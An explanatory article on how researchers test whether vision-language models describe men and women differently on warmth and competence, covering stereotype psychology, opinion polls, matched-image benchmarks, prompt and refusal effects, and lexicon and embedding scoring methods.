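# Competence and warmth stereotypes about men and women in vision-language models' descriptions of people

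## What are warmth and competence, and how do people rate men and women on them?

A vision-language model is an artificial intelligence system that takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, describe pictures for blind users and answer questions about images. Many of those images show people, so researchers have asked whether the models describe men and women differently, and in particular whether they emphasize friendliness for one gender and ability for the other. Psychologists call these two qualities warmth and competence, and hold that human stereotypes vary mainly along them.

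Suppose a model captions two photographs of the same scene, in which someone stands at a whiteboard in front of four colleagues. When that person is a man, the model writes, "A confident manager takes his team through the quarterly plan." When it is a woman, the model writes, "A friendly manager shares the quarterly plan with her team, smiling warmly." Both of these invented captions are flattering, but someone choosing between the two managers for a harder job from the captions alone would know that the man seems sure of himself and the woman seems pleasant to work with. A single pair proves nothing, since the woman may really have been smiling. The same pattern across thousands of pictures would matter more, because people often read the text instead of looking at the picture, and experimenters have begun to test whether such wording changes decisions about the people described.

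Most vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model. The image encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Developers often train it on huge collections of captioned images, so that the numbers for a picture end up close to the numbers for text that fits it. A connector, usually a much smaller network, converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the picture much like text placed before the prompt. It writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, picking each from the continuations it computes to be likely. The last stage of training, called instruction tuning, uses examples that combine an image, a request and a good answer. Without it, the model might respond to "Describe this person" with any plausible continuation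 instead of a description. A word such as "confident" therefore depends on both what the encoder picked up from the pixels and what the language model learned about which words go together, and the caption doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Intent and ability

Interest in warmth and competence goes back to the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) start from the idea that people who meet a stranger or a member of another group want to know what the other person intends and how well they can carry it out. Warmth, which concerns intent, is how friendly, sincere and trustworthy a person seems to others. Competence, which concerns the capability to act on that intent, is how able, skilled and effective the person seems.

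Fiske and colleagues argued that many stereotypes are mixed, favorable on either warmth or competence and unfavorable on the other. Psychologists had previously treated prejudice mostly as plain dislike. In American stereotypes, elderly people are warm but not competent and attract pity, while rich people are competent but not warm and attract envy. Groups seen as low on both, such as welfare recipients, attract contempt, and people tend to reserve admiration for their own group and its allies. The theory also predicts that high-status groups will be seen as competent and that groups that compete with the rest of society will be seen as cold. In the paper's second study, the correlation was 0.98 between a group's perceived status and its perceived competence, and −0.64 between competition and warmth.

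Women appear in two of these positions at once. In the first study, 73 students and 38 other adults, mostly from Massachusetts, used five-point scales to rate how American society views 23 groups, rather than how they viewed the groups themselves. The students rated housewives 1.48 points higher on warmth than on competence, and businesswomen 0.90 points higher on competence than on warmth. The other adults' ratings followed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.99 and 0.82. The stereotype applied to a woman therefore depends a good deal on the role people see her in. This complicates any study of pictures, because a photograph always shows a woman in a particular setting or particular clothes, such as a kitchen or a suit, which can suggest a role.

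The general categories "men" and "women" first appeared in the second study, in which 148 students rated 25 groups. The students rated men 1.09 points higher on competence than on warmth, and men fell into a cluster with professionals and rich people. They rated women 0.44 points higher on warmth than on competence, but women's cluster scored high on both, at about 3.8 out of 5 on each. So the stereotype of women in general was not one of incompetence. This result calls for some caution because three quarters of the raters were women, and Fiske and colleagues interpret the cluster that scored high on both dimensions as the raters' own groups.

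Later researchers found both dimensions too coarse. They divided warmth into a social side (friendly, empathetic) and a moral side (honest, fair), usually called sociability and morality. Competence in the broad sense includes ability (intelligent, capable) and assertiveness (confident, ambitious). A single text can score differently on these facets. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, had people rate what 1,633 short texts, mostly social media posts, conveyed about a named person or group. One hostile post about Hillary Clinton got the lowest possible score on trust, their name for morality, but a moderately high score on competence. The raters also agreed less about competence than about warmth. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and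 0.30 for competence. Angry posts about politicians are very different from captions, but the low agreement is a reason to doubt that the competence a text conveys is obvious.

Agency (assertiveness and drive) and communion (care for others) overlap with much of what competence and warmth describe, but psychologists group the four terms differently. In *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016) divide agency into competence and assertiveness, and communion into warmth and morality. They divide agency because reaching a goal takes both ability and motivation. Calling someone ambitious implies motivation, while calling someone capable implies only that the person will do well if motivated. They tested the scheme on 1,808 people in Europe, Asia, Australia and the United States, and found that a two-dimension model and a four-facet model both fitted the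 answers well. The participants were rating themselves, so the result is less direct evidence of how people rate strangers.

This nesting matters because ability and assertiveness don't always move together. Fiske and colleagues' first competence scale included "confident", "independent" and "competitive" alongside "competent" and "intelligent", but they dropped "independent" and "competitive" from the second. Two researchers can therefore both report a result on "competence" after measuring rather different things. For gender, the choice of traits changes the answer, as opinion polls show.

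### What people now believe about men and women

The best long-run evidence comes from the United States. Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, pooled 16 nationally representative polls of 30,093 adults from 1946 to 2018. Respondents said whether each trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. Three of the researchers independently sorted the traits into communion (13 traits, among them affectionate, patient and emotional), agency (17, among them ambitious, decisive and stubborn) and competence (10, among them intelligent, creative and organized). The study is especially useful here because it separates agency from competence.

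Their main measure is the share of people who chose women, leaving out those who answered "equal". If 300 people say ambition is truer of women, 500 say it is truer of men and 200 see no difference, the score is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%. A score above 50% means more people chose women than men. The averages over all the polls were as follows:

| Dimension | Chose women, among those who saw a difference | Answered "equal" | Trend in the choice of women, 1946–2018 |
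|---|---|---|---|
| Communion | 85% | 24% | Rising |
| Agency | 32% | 33% | No significant change |
| Competence | 64% | 39% | Rising |
| Intelligence alone | 66% | 59% | Rising |

Opinion changed most on communion. In 1946, 54% of those who saw a difference called women the more communal sex, and by 2018 97% did. Men kept their lead on agency throughout those seven decades, even as women entered the labor force in large numbers. The lead on competence passed from men to women. In 1946, 34% of those who saw a difference in intelligence gave women the advantage, and in 2018 65% did. Female respondents were more likely than male respondents to favor women on competence, but by 2018 even the men who saw a difference chose women more often than they chose men.

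Most Americans see no difference in intelligence between men and women, so the 65% does not mean that most think women are more intelligent. The University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, a short account of the same research, reports that 9% of all respondents in the 2018 poll thought women were more intelligent, 5% thought men were, and the rest saw no difference or gave no preference. Across all the competence traits, the share who answered "equal" rose from 25% in 1946 to 70% in 2018. The main change is therefore that fewer people see a difference in competence, and the minority who still do now tend to favour women.

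Some of these trends are better supported than others. The polls moved from doorstep interviews to telephones and then to online panels. Once Eagly and colleagues accounted for this change, the rises for communion and intelligence were no longer statistically significant. The rise for intelligence also depends heavily on a single poll from 1946. The trend for competence as a whole held up in every check they ran.

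*The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes* (Hentschel, Heilman and Peus, 2019) found a similar split using a different method. In the study, 628 American adults recruited online described men, women or themselves on several scales for agency and several for communion. Both men and women rated the two genders equal on "instrumental competence", roughly the ability to get things done, and described women as more communal. On the other agency scales, men generally described women as less agentic than men, while women described women as less assertive but just as independent and just as competent at leadership. Averaging all the agency scales into one score would have hidden the agreement on competence.

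People outside the United States hold similar stereotypes. The University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026) summarizes polls that Christa Nater and colleagues analyzed from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents. In every nation, most respondents considered men more agentic and women more communal. In most nations, most respondents considered men and women equally competent.

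Both research groups explain the pattern by social roles. People see what work men and women do and infer their character from it. Women remain concentrated in care, teaching and service work, which calls for communal behavior. Nater's team found that the communal stereotype of women was stronger in nations where this concentration is greater. Belief in equal competence was more common where women earn a larger share of university degrees. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) adds that in nations where women held more political power, people credited women with more communion but not with more agency. The researchers suspect this is because women in government tend to run agencies for families and children, and less often finance or defense. Because the comparison is between nations, it cannot establish that the roles cause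 the beliefs, though the theory did predict the pattern.

This gives two different human baselines for testing vision-language models. A model that made women sound less intelligent than men would be reproducing a belief that was common in 1946 but is now rare, while one that made them sound less assertive would be reproducing a belief that is still common nearly everywhere.

### A favorable stereotype is still a stereotype

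Women rate fairly well across the dimensions overall, with a very large advantage on communion, a slight one on competence and a disadvantage on agency. Psychologists have known since the late 1980s that people rate women in general more positively than men, which they call the "women are wonderful" effect. Fiske and colleagues point out that the praise is mostly for warmth. They suggest that when people think of women in general, they picture the traditional homemaker, so their liking comes with an assumption that women belong in the home. Some communal traits are also less likable than others, and Eagly and colleagues found that respondents in the polls assigned these to women even more readily than the likable ones.

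A flattering generalization credits a person with a quality because of her group, whether or not she has it, and it can do harm in at least two ways. First, it can leave out other qualities that matter. In Northwestern University's announcement of the poll study, Eagly said that women's reputation for communion is an advantage in a job market that increasingly rewards social skills. But she said that most leadership roles call for more agency than communion, so a reputation for less ambition and decisiveness counts against women there. Second, people can come to demand the quality from everyone in the group. *Behind Closed Doors*, a paper on beliefs about women that run against the communal stereotype, reviews earlier findings that women who act assertively, or who fail to act warmly, meet social and economic penalties. Men face a version of this too. Nater gives the example of a man who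 is an exceptionally caring teacher of young children, whom people may find objectionable as well as surprising.

This is also why a simple test for bias can miss the difference between the two managers at the whiteboard. Software that scores only how positive a text is would give "confident" and "friendly" similar scores, so the test would show no difference in how the model treated the man and the woman.

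## How do researchers get comparable descriptions of men and women?

To test whether a model calls one manager "confident" and another "friendly" because of their gender, researchers need pictures of men and women that differ in little else. Ordinary photographs usually differ in other ways too. If a collection shows more men in suits and more women in kitchens, a model that responds only to clothing and setting will still describe the men and women differently. Statisticians call a feature like the suit a confounder, because its effect is easy to mistake for that of gender.

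Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured how common such features are in four photograph collections that researchers often use to test for gender bias. They reduced each photograph to a single kind of information and trained a small classifier to guess the person's gender from it. They shrank the image to 8 by 8 pixels to test color, kept only a detector's list of objects to test objects, and blacked out the person to test background. The photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 71–81% of the time from the object list, 58–66% from the background and 56–68% from color. The object list for one tennis photograph includes a skirt, so clothes probably explain part of the classifier's accuracy from objects.

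### Balanced photographs

One approach is to select real photographs carefully. For *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants*, Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024) built VL-Gender, a set of 5,000 images with 1,000 from each of five sources: MIAP, PHASE, PATA, and two versions of the face collection FairFace, one with a narrow margin around the face and one with a wide margin. They balanced the set by gender, and by ethnicity where the source had labels for it. The gender labels record perceived gender, which annotators judged from appearance, as either "male" or "female".

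Girrbach and colleagues left out children and teenagers. They cropped the MIAP and PHASE photographs to the person and dropped PHASE images whose labels mentioned an activity, such as sport or playing music. They considered occupation the main remaining confounder, so they asked InternVL2-40B, a vision-language model outside their study, whether it could recognize a particular job in each of the 204,671 candidate images. They removed every image for which the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.25. On 5,971 of the images, InternVL2-40B's decisions matched GPT-4V's 90% of the time.

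That agreement doesn't show that people would have made the same decisions, since two models can make the same mistakes. The filter also deals only with jobs. Girrbach and colleagues give the example of a model that credits people in suits with more skills, but a suit doesn't necessarily reveal a job, so the filter may miss it. Balancing the numbers of men and women also doesn't make their hairstyles, jewelry or smiles comparable.

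### How far objects and backgrounds move the scores

Hirota and colleagues then tested how much these remaining differences matter. They altered the photographs in their four collections by shifting the colors, changing the brightness, blurring the background or blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects. According to the appendix of *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, people who viewed samples of the most heavily altered images still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time.

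The researchers then put closed questions to six models, such as whether the pictured person was selfish or could become a teacher. Their bias score was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. They compared the score on the original photographs, *M*, with the score on the altered ones, *M′*:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M - M'}{M}\right|$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 30% of men and 26% of women in the original photographs, and for 30% and 28% in the altered ones. The score falls from 0.04 to 0.02, so Δ is 50%.

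Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by an average of 20%. The same alteration changed Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 41% on the FACET collection and InternVL-2.5-8B's by 49% on MIAP. The weakest background blur changed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 166% on the COCO-gender collection. A change above 100% means the score more than doubled or crossed zero. Changes in brightness, which carried little information about gender in most of the collections, usually moved the scores by less than 10%. The alterations also changed how the models ranked. On FACET, Qwen2-VL-7B went from least biased to second most biased when objects were blacked out.

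Some of these percentages exaggerate the change. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores below 0.005, but a score that moves from 0.01 to 0.02 still counts as a 100% change. Black patches also make a picture look strange, which may itself affect a model's response. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone ranking models with ordinary photographs. The test used closed questions and models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Free descriptions are probably affected at least as much, because they usually mention the objects and the setting.

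Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection free of such features, because many of them have no labels and aggressive removal could also delete useful information. They instead propose reporting each bias score together with its average Δ. They would regard a model with a score of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a score of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%. They also suggest combining the two numbers as bias × (1 + αΔ), where α sets how much stability counts. The ranking depends on α. With Δ written as a fraction and α set to 1, the two models get 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still looks better. The order reverses only when α is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids an arbitrary choice of α.

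### Counterfactual images

Researchers can instead keep the surroundings the same by using counterfactual images, which are sets of near-identical pictures meant to differ only in an attribute such as gender. The largest collection, *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023), has about 171,000 images.

Howard and colleagues began with captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Each caption combined one of 260 occupations with two of three attributes, which were gender (two options), race (six groups) and physical characteristic (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). With four opening phrases, this gave 54,080 captions. They then generated images from captions with Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

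Changing a single word in the caption can change the whole picture, including the room behind the doctor. To prevent this, Howard and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt. As it works, the generator computes a map of which parts of the picture correspond to which words of the caption. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses this map across captions, so the doctor and the room stay in roughly the same place. If the pictures share the map for too many steps, though, the generator can't make larger changes, such as a different body shape. They therefore made 100 candidates for each caption, with varying amounts of sharing, and kept only good sets.

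The researchers filtered out images that fitted the caption poorly, sets whose images were too dissimilar, sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and sets in which the intended attributes were hard to detect. This left 13,824 sets with 170,832 images. They checked 100 sets by hand and found that 97.5% of the images matched their captions. The check covered only the match to the caption, so a female doctor may still differ from the male doctor in expression or clothes. About 25,000 of the images come from captions that specify race and a physical characteristic but no gender, which leaves roughly 146,000 for comparing men and women directly.

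BASIC, a smaller collection, adds control over color. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias in Large Vision Language Models*, built it as follows:

1. They collected 181 occupations and had the language model GPT-4 write five actions for each, which gave 905 scenes.
2. For each scene, they generated a "seed" image of an Asian man in white clothing on a gray background.
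3. They edited each seed into 12 versions, showing a man and a woman from each of six racial groups. They instructed the generator to avoid a different pose, position or background.
4. They made a red and a blue version of every white image, for 36 images per scene and 32,580 in total.
5. They removed unsafe images and those that fitted their prompts poorly. If any of an occupation's 180 images failed, they dropped the whole occupation.

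The final collection has 18,360 images across 102 occupations. The strict last step kept men and women exactly matched in number and scene, but it dropped 79 occupations that the generator handled less well. Controlling color was worthwhile, since descriptions from all eight models that Choi and colleagues tested scored lower on competence for blue images than for red ones.

Every picture of a woman in BASIC was made by editing a seed picture of a man, which is a weakness for research on gender. The pictures of women needed larger changes than the pictures of men, so they may contain more traces of editing. They also keep a pose and an outfit that the generator first drew for a man. If models describe the women as more "confident", the inherited pose might be responsible. Repeating the procedure from female seeds would help test this. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that facial expression,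 brightness and posture may still affect the descriptions.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tried to combine control with realism. They took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and edited only the faces, producing ten versions of each photograph, or 480 images. Because the clothes, body and background stay the same, a woman's face may end up on a recognizably male body. Editing may also change the person's expression. Chen and colleagues checked for both problems and concluded that neither explained their results.

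Critics also object to the whole idea of counterfactuals, arguing that one can't switch a person's gender while leaving the rest of their life unchanged. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) collected model responses to the SocialCounterfactuals images in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. They agree with the critics about people but reply that they are changing pictures. That reply is sound as long as the question is whether a model reacts to visible signs of gender. It leaves open how the model treats men and women in everyday photographs, where clothes, settings and poses differ along with gender. Real photographs are better evidence for that question, despite their confounders.

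### Standardized faces

Psychologists have long used sets of face photographs taken under identical conditions, and some researchers now show these to models. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping in Vision-Language Models*, chose 40 faces from the RADIATE set, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. All have a neutral expression and a closed mouth, with the same background, lighting and pose. Because nobody is smiling, a smile can't explain why a model describes one person as friendlier than another.

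Lee and colleagues also had 415 people rate, on a seven-point scale, how typically male or female and how typically Black or White the faces looked. These ratings let them test whether a model responds more strongly to a more feminine face, which they couldn't do with gender labels alone.

The faces are real and free of editing artifacts, but there are only 20 men and 20 women. With so few people, the two groups could easily differ on average in age, hair or attractiveness. Lee and colleagues had each model write 50 stories per face, which gives a good measure of how the model responds to those 40 people but doesn't make the sample of people any larger. A bare face also gives the model almost nothing else to write about, unlike most pictures people ask models to describe.

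### What the prompt asks for

Even with perfectly matched pictures, the prompt affects what a model writes. Choi and colleagues used "Describe this person objectively" because they wanted a prompt that implied no particular situation and offered no fixed answers. The word "objectively" should steer a model toward visible details such as hair, clothes and posture, so any remarks about character are the model's own addition and therefore informative. However, there may be few such remarks, and the instruction could suppress differences that would appear after an ordinary request for a caption.

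Howard, Fraser and colleagues used several prompts that left more room for judgment. In one, the model had to list five keywords describing the person's characteristics, and in another, five describing personality traits. The personality prompt required claims about character that no photograph can support. This made differences easy to count but gave the model little chance to leave character out. The researchers also tried narrower prompts for keywords about competency or trustworthiness, which fixed the dimension in advance.

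A third prompt presents the person as a character the user has designed and asks for a detailed backstory. The model can then invent a childhood, a career and a family without saying anything false about a real person. The backstories show which life stories the model associates with which faces, but they are poor evidence of how it would caption a photograph. They can also differ in length between groups. One model, LLaVA-7b, wrote backstories for White women that were on average three times as long as those for Indian women. A longer text can contain more words about warmth or competence, so researchers need to count these words as a share of the text.

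Another prompt tells the model to describe itself as if it were the person in the image. People tend to present themselves favorably, and a model imitating them is likely to do the same. A difference between the self-descriptions it writes for men and for women may reflect how it imitates each group talking about themselves, which is related but not identical to how it would describe them.

Models' replies also vary partly at random, so a single reply is weak evidence under any of these prompts. Howard, Fraser and colleagues generated three replies for each combination of image and prompt, and collected more than 57 million in total.

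### When the model refuses

Developers train many models to decline questions that call for judgments about a person's appearance. These refusals often aren't random, so they can bias a comparison between men and women as well as shrink the sample. Suppose a model would give 90 out of 100 men a warmth score of 5 and the other 10 a score of 1, and would score 100 women the same way. Both groups would average 4.6. If the model refuses to describe the 10 low-scoring women, the women's average rises to 5.0 while the men's stays at 4.6, even though the model would have described the two groups identically.

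When Howard, Fraser and colleagues asked GPT-4o for five keywords about a person's characteristics, it refused for 5.9% of the images of obese women and 4.0% of those of obese men, but for no more than 1.5% in any other group. It refused more often for women than for men in all five physical categories, though most of the gaps were below one percentage point. Other models were most likely to write insulting text about the obese people in these images, so the refusals may have hidden some of GPT-4o's worst descriptions.

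Other models refuse far more often. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates of 35–51% for Qwen2-VL and 49–65% for Phi-3.5-Vision, depending on the racial group shown, while four other models stayed at about 2% or below. Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision both refused most often for Asian people. Some refusals were blank, some were explicit, and some were general statements about not judging people by appearance. These statements are easy to overlook in a large study because software might score them as descriptions of the person. Models can also respond differently when given the same prompt and image again. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that Google's Gemini refused less often than OpenAI's GPT and was more consistent across repeated requests.

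To limit the effect of missing replies, researchers can drop both pictures of a matched pair when either one has no reply, and report how many they lost from each group. Chen and colleagues, who had models choose between two versions of the same photograph, discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because of refusals, and report that the share they kept was similar for men and women. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by trying more than 50 wordings until they found one that every model in their study would answer, a request for a 50-word story about the person's typical day. But what the study measured then depended partly on which requests the models would answer.

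Direct questions about a person are the hardest method to make work, because newer models often give no usable answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested newer models on a sample of 300 prompts from VL-Gender. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98%, and three openly available models to 71–90%. Asking for a caption usually avoids refusals, but the researchers point out that it brings back the problem of objects and backgrounds.

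One method is to attach a face photograph with a note that it shows the user, then ask for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the five models tested this way refused. If the stories for male and female users contain different kinds of characters, the model has responded to the photograph. But this measures how a model adapts its writing to the supposed user, which it could do without describing men and women differently in captions.

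## How is a description given a warmth score and a competence score?

Matched pictures can leave researchers with thousands of pairs of descriptions. To compare them, they need a method that turns each text into one number for warmth and another for competence. Suppose a model writes these captions for a woman and a man at the same whiteboard:

- Text A: "A friendly manager shares the quarterly plan with her team."
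- Text B: "A friendly, capable manager shares the quarterly plan with his team."

Most readers would find the two managers equally warm and the man slightly more competent, because the word "capable" appears only in his caption. Some methods researchers use give a different result.

### Counting words

A lexicon count is the share of words in a text that appear on a list of warmth words or competence words. Suppose "friendly" is the only warmth word in these texts and "capable" the only competence word. Text A then scores 10% on warmth (one word out of ten) and 0% on competence, while text B scores 9% on both. The count reflects the difference in competence, but it also gives the man a slightly lower warmth score because "capable" made his caption longer.

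*Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021) presents word lists that several later studies use. The researchers started with 341 words that psychologists had used to measure traits such as sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness. These seed words covered only 20% of the words that 201 survey participants wrote about various social groups, so the researchers added related words from WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms, antonyms and other relatives. The final 28 dictionaries contain 14,449 words and covered 84% of the answers in a new survey.

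The dictionaries for these traits also mark most words as high or low, so "friendly" counts as +1 and "unfriendly" as −1. A text can therefore have two scores for warmth. Prevalence is how much of the text concerns warmth at all, and direction is the average of the +1s and −1s. A caption that calls someone unfriendly has a high prevalence but a low direction. Texts A and B both have a warmth direction of +1, which agrees with the reader's impression, but text A has no competence direction because it contains no competence words.

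Howard and colleagues used the competence dictionaries to measure how often competence words appeared in models' replies to their counterfactual images. If a dictionary includes words such as "incompetent", this frequency measures how much a model writes about competence, which isn't quite the same as how competent it makes people sound.

To test their dictionaries on ordinary prose, Nicolas and colleagues had two people rate 500 obituaries and compared the ratings with the direction scores. The correlations were 0.39 for ability, 0.34 for sociability, 0.29 for assertiveness and 0.26 for morality. The two raters often disagreed, so no method could have matched them closely. The correlations are still weak, as even the highest means that the score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings. Captions, like obituaries, are mostly favorable, so the dictionaries may well have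 similar trouble with captions.

Nicolas and colleagues point out that word counts miss negation, modifiers and sarcasm. If text B read "a friendly but not very capable manager", "capable" would still count as a competence word for the man. Words with several meanings also cause errors. The morality dictionary includes "setup" because it can mean a plot to incriminate someone, so a caption that mentions a photographer's "camera setup" would be counted as containing a word for immorality. Captions contain many other ambiguous words, as in "warm lighting" and "a smart jacket".

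*Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) gives words graded scores instead of a plus or a minus. Mohammad had English speakers rate about 26,000 words from −3 (very untrustworthy or very unsociable) to +3 (very trustworthy or very sociable), then averaged about eight sociability ratings and eleven trust ratings for each word. A word's warmth score is whichever average is further from zero, because he reasons that someone can seem warm by being kind or by being honest, without being both. "Uplifting" scores 3 on sociability and 0.67 on trust, so its warmth score is 3. When he split the ratings randomly into halves and computed scores from each, the two sets correlated at 0.94 or higher, so another group of similar raters would probably produce much the same scores.

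Mohammad scores a text by subtracting the percentage of low-warmth words from the percentage of high-warmth words. Reliable scores for words don't guarantee sensible scores for captions, however. Many words for inanimate objects count as moderately unsociable, so a caption that lists everything on a desk could get a lower warmth score than one that mentions only the person sitting there. Since photographs of men and women often contain different objects, this could create a gender difference even if the model described the people identically. Researchers should also remove gendered nouns before counting, because "father" and "mother" are high in competence on this list and "grandmother" is low.

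The competence scores need particular care in research on gender because Mohammad takes them from an earlier lexicon whose raters judged "dominance", and treats the two terms as equivalent. Dominance seems closer to power and assertiveness than to skill. In American opinion polls, people who see a difference between men and women tend to consider men more agentic and women more competent. A dominance list might therefore show that a set of captions favors men on "competence" when a list of ability words would show no difference or favor women.

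Mohammad warns against drawing conclusions about a single sentence from its word scores and recommends comparing large amounts of text. Using thousands of captions tends to cancel out random mistakes but not mistakes that depend on gender. If a model often wrote "not smiling" about women and rarely about men, counting "smiling" as a warm word could wrongly raise women's warmth scores.

### The projection score

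Choi and colleagues object that word counts ignore context, and use embeddings instead. An embedding represents the meaning of a word or text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 measures this similarity. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Choi and colleagues use Sentence-Transformer, software that computes one embedding for a whole text, so the words around "friendly" can affect the result.

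They compute the similarities as follows:

1. They average the embeddings of words for high warmth, such as "friendly", "trustworthy" and "sincere", and scale the result to length 1. This gives the warmth vector, $\mathbf{u}_w$.
2. They do the same with "competent", "confident", "capable", "efficient", "intelligent" and "skillful" to get the competence vector, $\mathbf{u}_c$.
3. They take the dot product of the two vectors, $d$, which shows how similar warmth words and competence words are to each other.
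4. They take the dot product of the text's embedding, $\mathbf{x}$, with each vector. This gives its raw similarity to the warmth words, $d_w$, and to the competence words, $d_c$.

These raw similarities are not yet the scores. Words for warmth and competence both praise people, so $d$ is probably well above zero, and even a text purely about competence will have some similarity to the warmth words. To separate the two dimensions, Choi and colleagues treat the embedding as the sum of an amount of warmth, $\alpha_w$, an amount of competence, $\alpha_c$, and a remainder at right angles to both vectors:

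$$\mathbf{x} = \alpha_w \mathbf{u}_w + \alpha_c \mathbf{u}_c + \text{remainder}$$

Taking the dot product of each side with $\mathbf{u}_w$, and then with $\mathbf{u}_c$, eliminates the remainder and leaves two equations:

$$d_w = \alpha_w + d\,\alpha_c \qquad\qquad d_c = d\,\alpha_w + \alpha_c$$

Their solution gives the warmth score and the competence score:

$$\alpha_w = \frac{d_w - d\,d_c}{1 - d^2} \qquad\qquad \alpha_c = \frac{d_c - d\,d_w}{1 - d^2}$$

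As an invented example, suppose $d$ is 0.6 and texts A and B both have a similarity of 0.30 to the warmth words. Text A's similarity to the competence words is also 0.30, because it is about a manager with a plan. The word "capable" raises text B's competence similarity to 0.35. Text A's warmth score is then (0.30 − 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.64, or 0.19, and text B's is (0.30 − 0.6 × 0.35) / 0.64, or 0.14.

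| | Similarity to warmth words | Similarity to competence words | Warmth score | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A (woman) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Text B (man) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

### A trade-off in the formula

The man's caption is exactly as similar to the warmth words as the woman's, but its warmth score is a quarter lower. Whenever $d$ is above zero, extra similarity to either the warmth words or the competence words lowers the score for the other trait. Choi and colleagues do not raise this objection, which comes from working through their formulas.

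The formula also applies to averages, so it can reverse the direction of a gender difference. Suppose descriptions of men are on average 0.02 more similar to the warmth words than descriptions of women, and 0.05 more similar to the competence words. If $d$ is 0.6, the difference in warmth scores is (0.02 − 0.6 × 0.05) / 0.64, or about −0.016, so men score as less warm even though their descriptions are closer to the warmth words.

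The trade-off would appear even if the descriptions had no pattern. If embeddings varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the two scores would be exactly $-d$, or −0.6 in this example. So when one gender scores higher on warmth and lower on competence, part of the contrast may come from the formula.

How much this matters depends on the size of $d$. Nicolas and colleagues computed a comparable figure of 0.896, the similarity between the average warmth and average competence embeddings for their own dictionaries. They used a different embedding model and included words for low warmth and low competence, so the value for Choi and colleagues' word lists could be quite different. If $d$ were 0.896, text B would score 0.41 on competence and −0.07 on warmth, so a caption that calls a man friendly would count as slightly cold.

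The formula works like a multiple regression, which estimates the contribution of one variable while holding another constant. The warmth score measures how much warmth a text has beyond what its competence alone would produce. If a text resembles the warmth words only because it is full of general praise, the correction rightly removes that resemblance. But most people who read that a model describes men as less warm would not understand it this way. Researchers who use the method should therefore report $d$ and the raw similarities along with the scores.

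### Scales built from opposites

Choi and colleagues build both vectors only from words for high warmth and high competence, which leaves the low end of each scale undefined. Embedding models often place opposites close together because words such as "friendly" and "unfriendly" occur in the same kinds of sentence. A caption about an unfriendly manager might therefore be almost as similar to the warmth words as a caption about a friendly one, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.30.

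The vectors also seem to capture more than warmth and competence. Choi and colleagues used them to find the warmth and competence words typical of each image color. The warmth words for white images included "plain" and "neutral", which have little to do with friendliness. The competence words for red images included "bright", which may simply describe the clothes.

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, define each scale by both of its ends. They average the embeddings of the seed words for warmth that Nicolas and colleagues collected, do the same for coldness, and subtract:

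$$\text{warmth direction} = \text{average of warm words} - \text{average of cold words}$$

Subtracting the similarity to cold words from the similarity to warm words cancels what the two sets have in common, such as being adjectives for personality. If the unfriendly manager's caption has a similarity of 0.28 to the warm words and 0.34 to the cold words, the difference is −0.06. A friendly caption with similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 gets +0.08, which clearly separates it from the unfriendly one.

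Fraser and colleagues tested their scales on 3,159 other words from the dictionaries. The scales placed 85% of the warmth words and 86% of the competence words at the correct end. With other embedding models, accuracy fell as low as 73%. Surveys place the American stereotype of Arabs low on both dimensions, but the competence scale placed it on the competent side. The researchers suspect this happened because the stereotype includes the words "dangerous" and "violent", which suggest that someone can carry out their aims. A caption that makes a man sound intimidating might raise his competence score in the same way.

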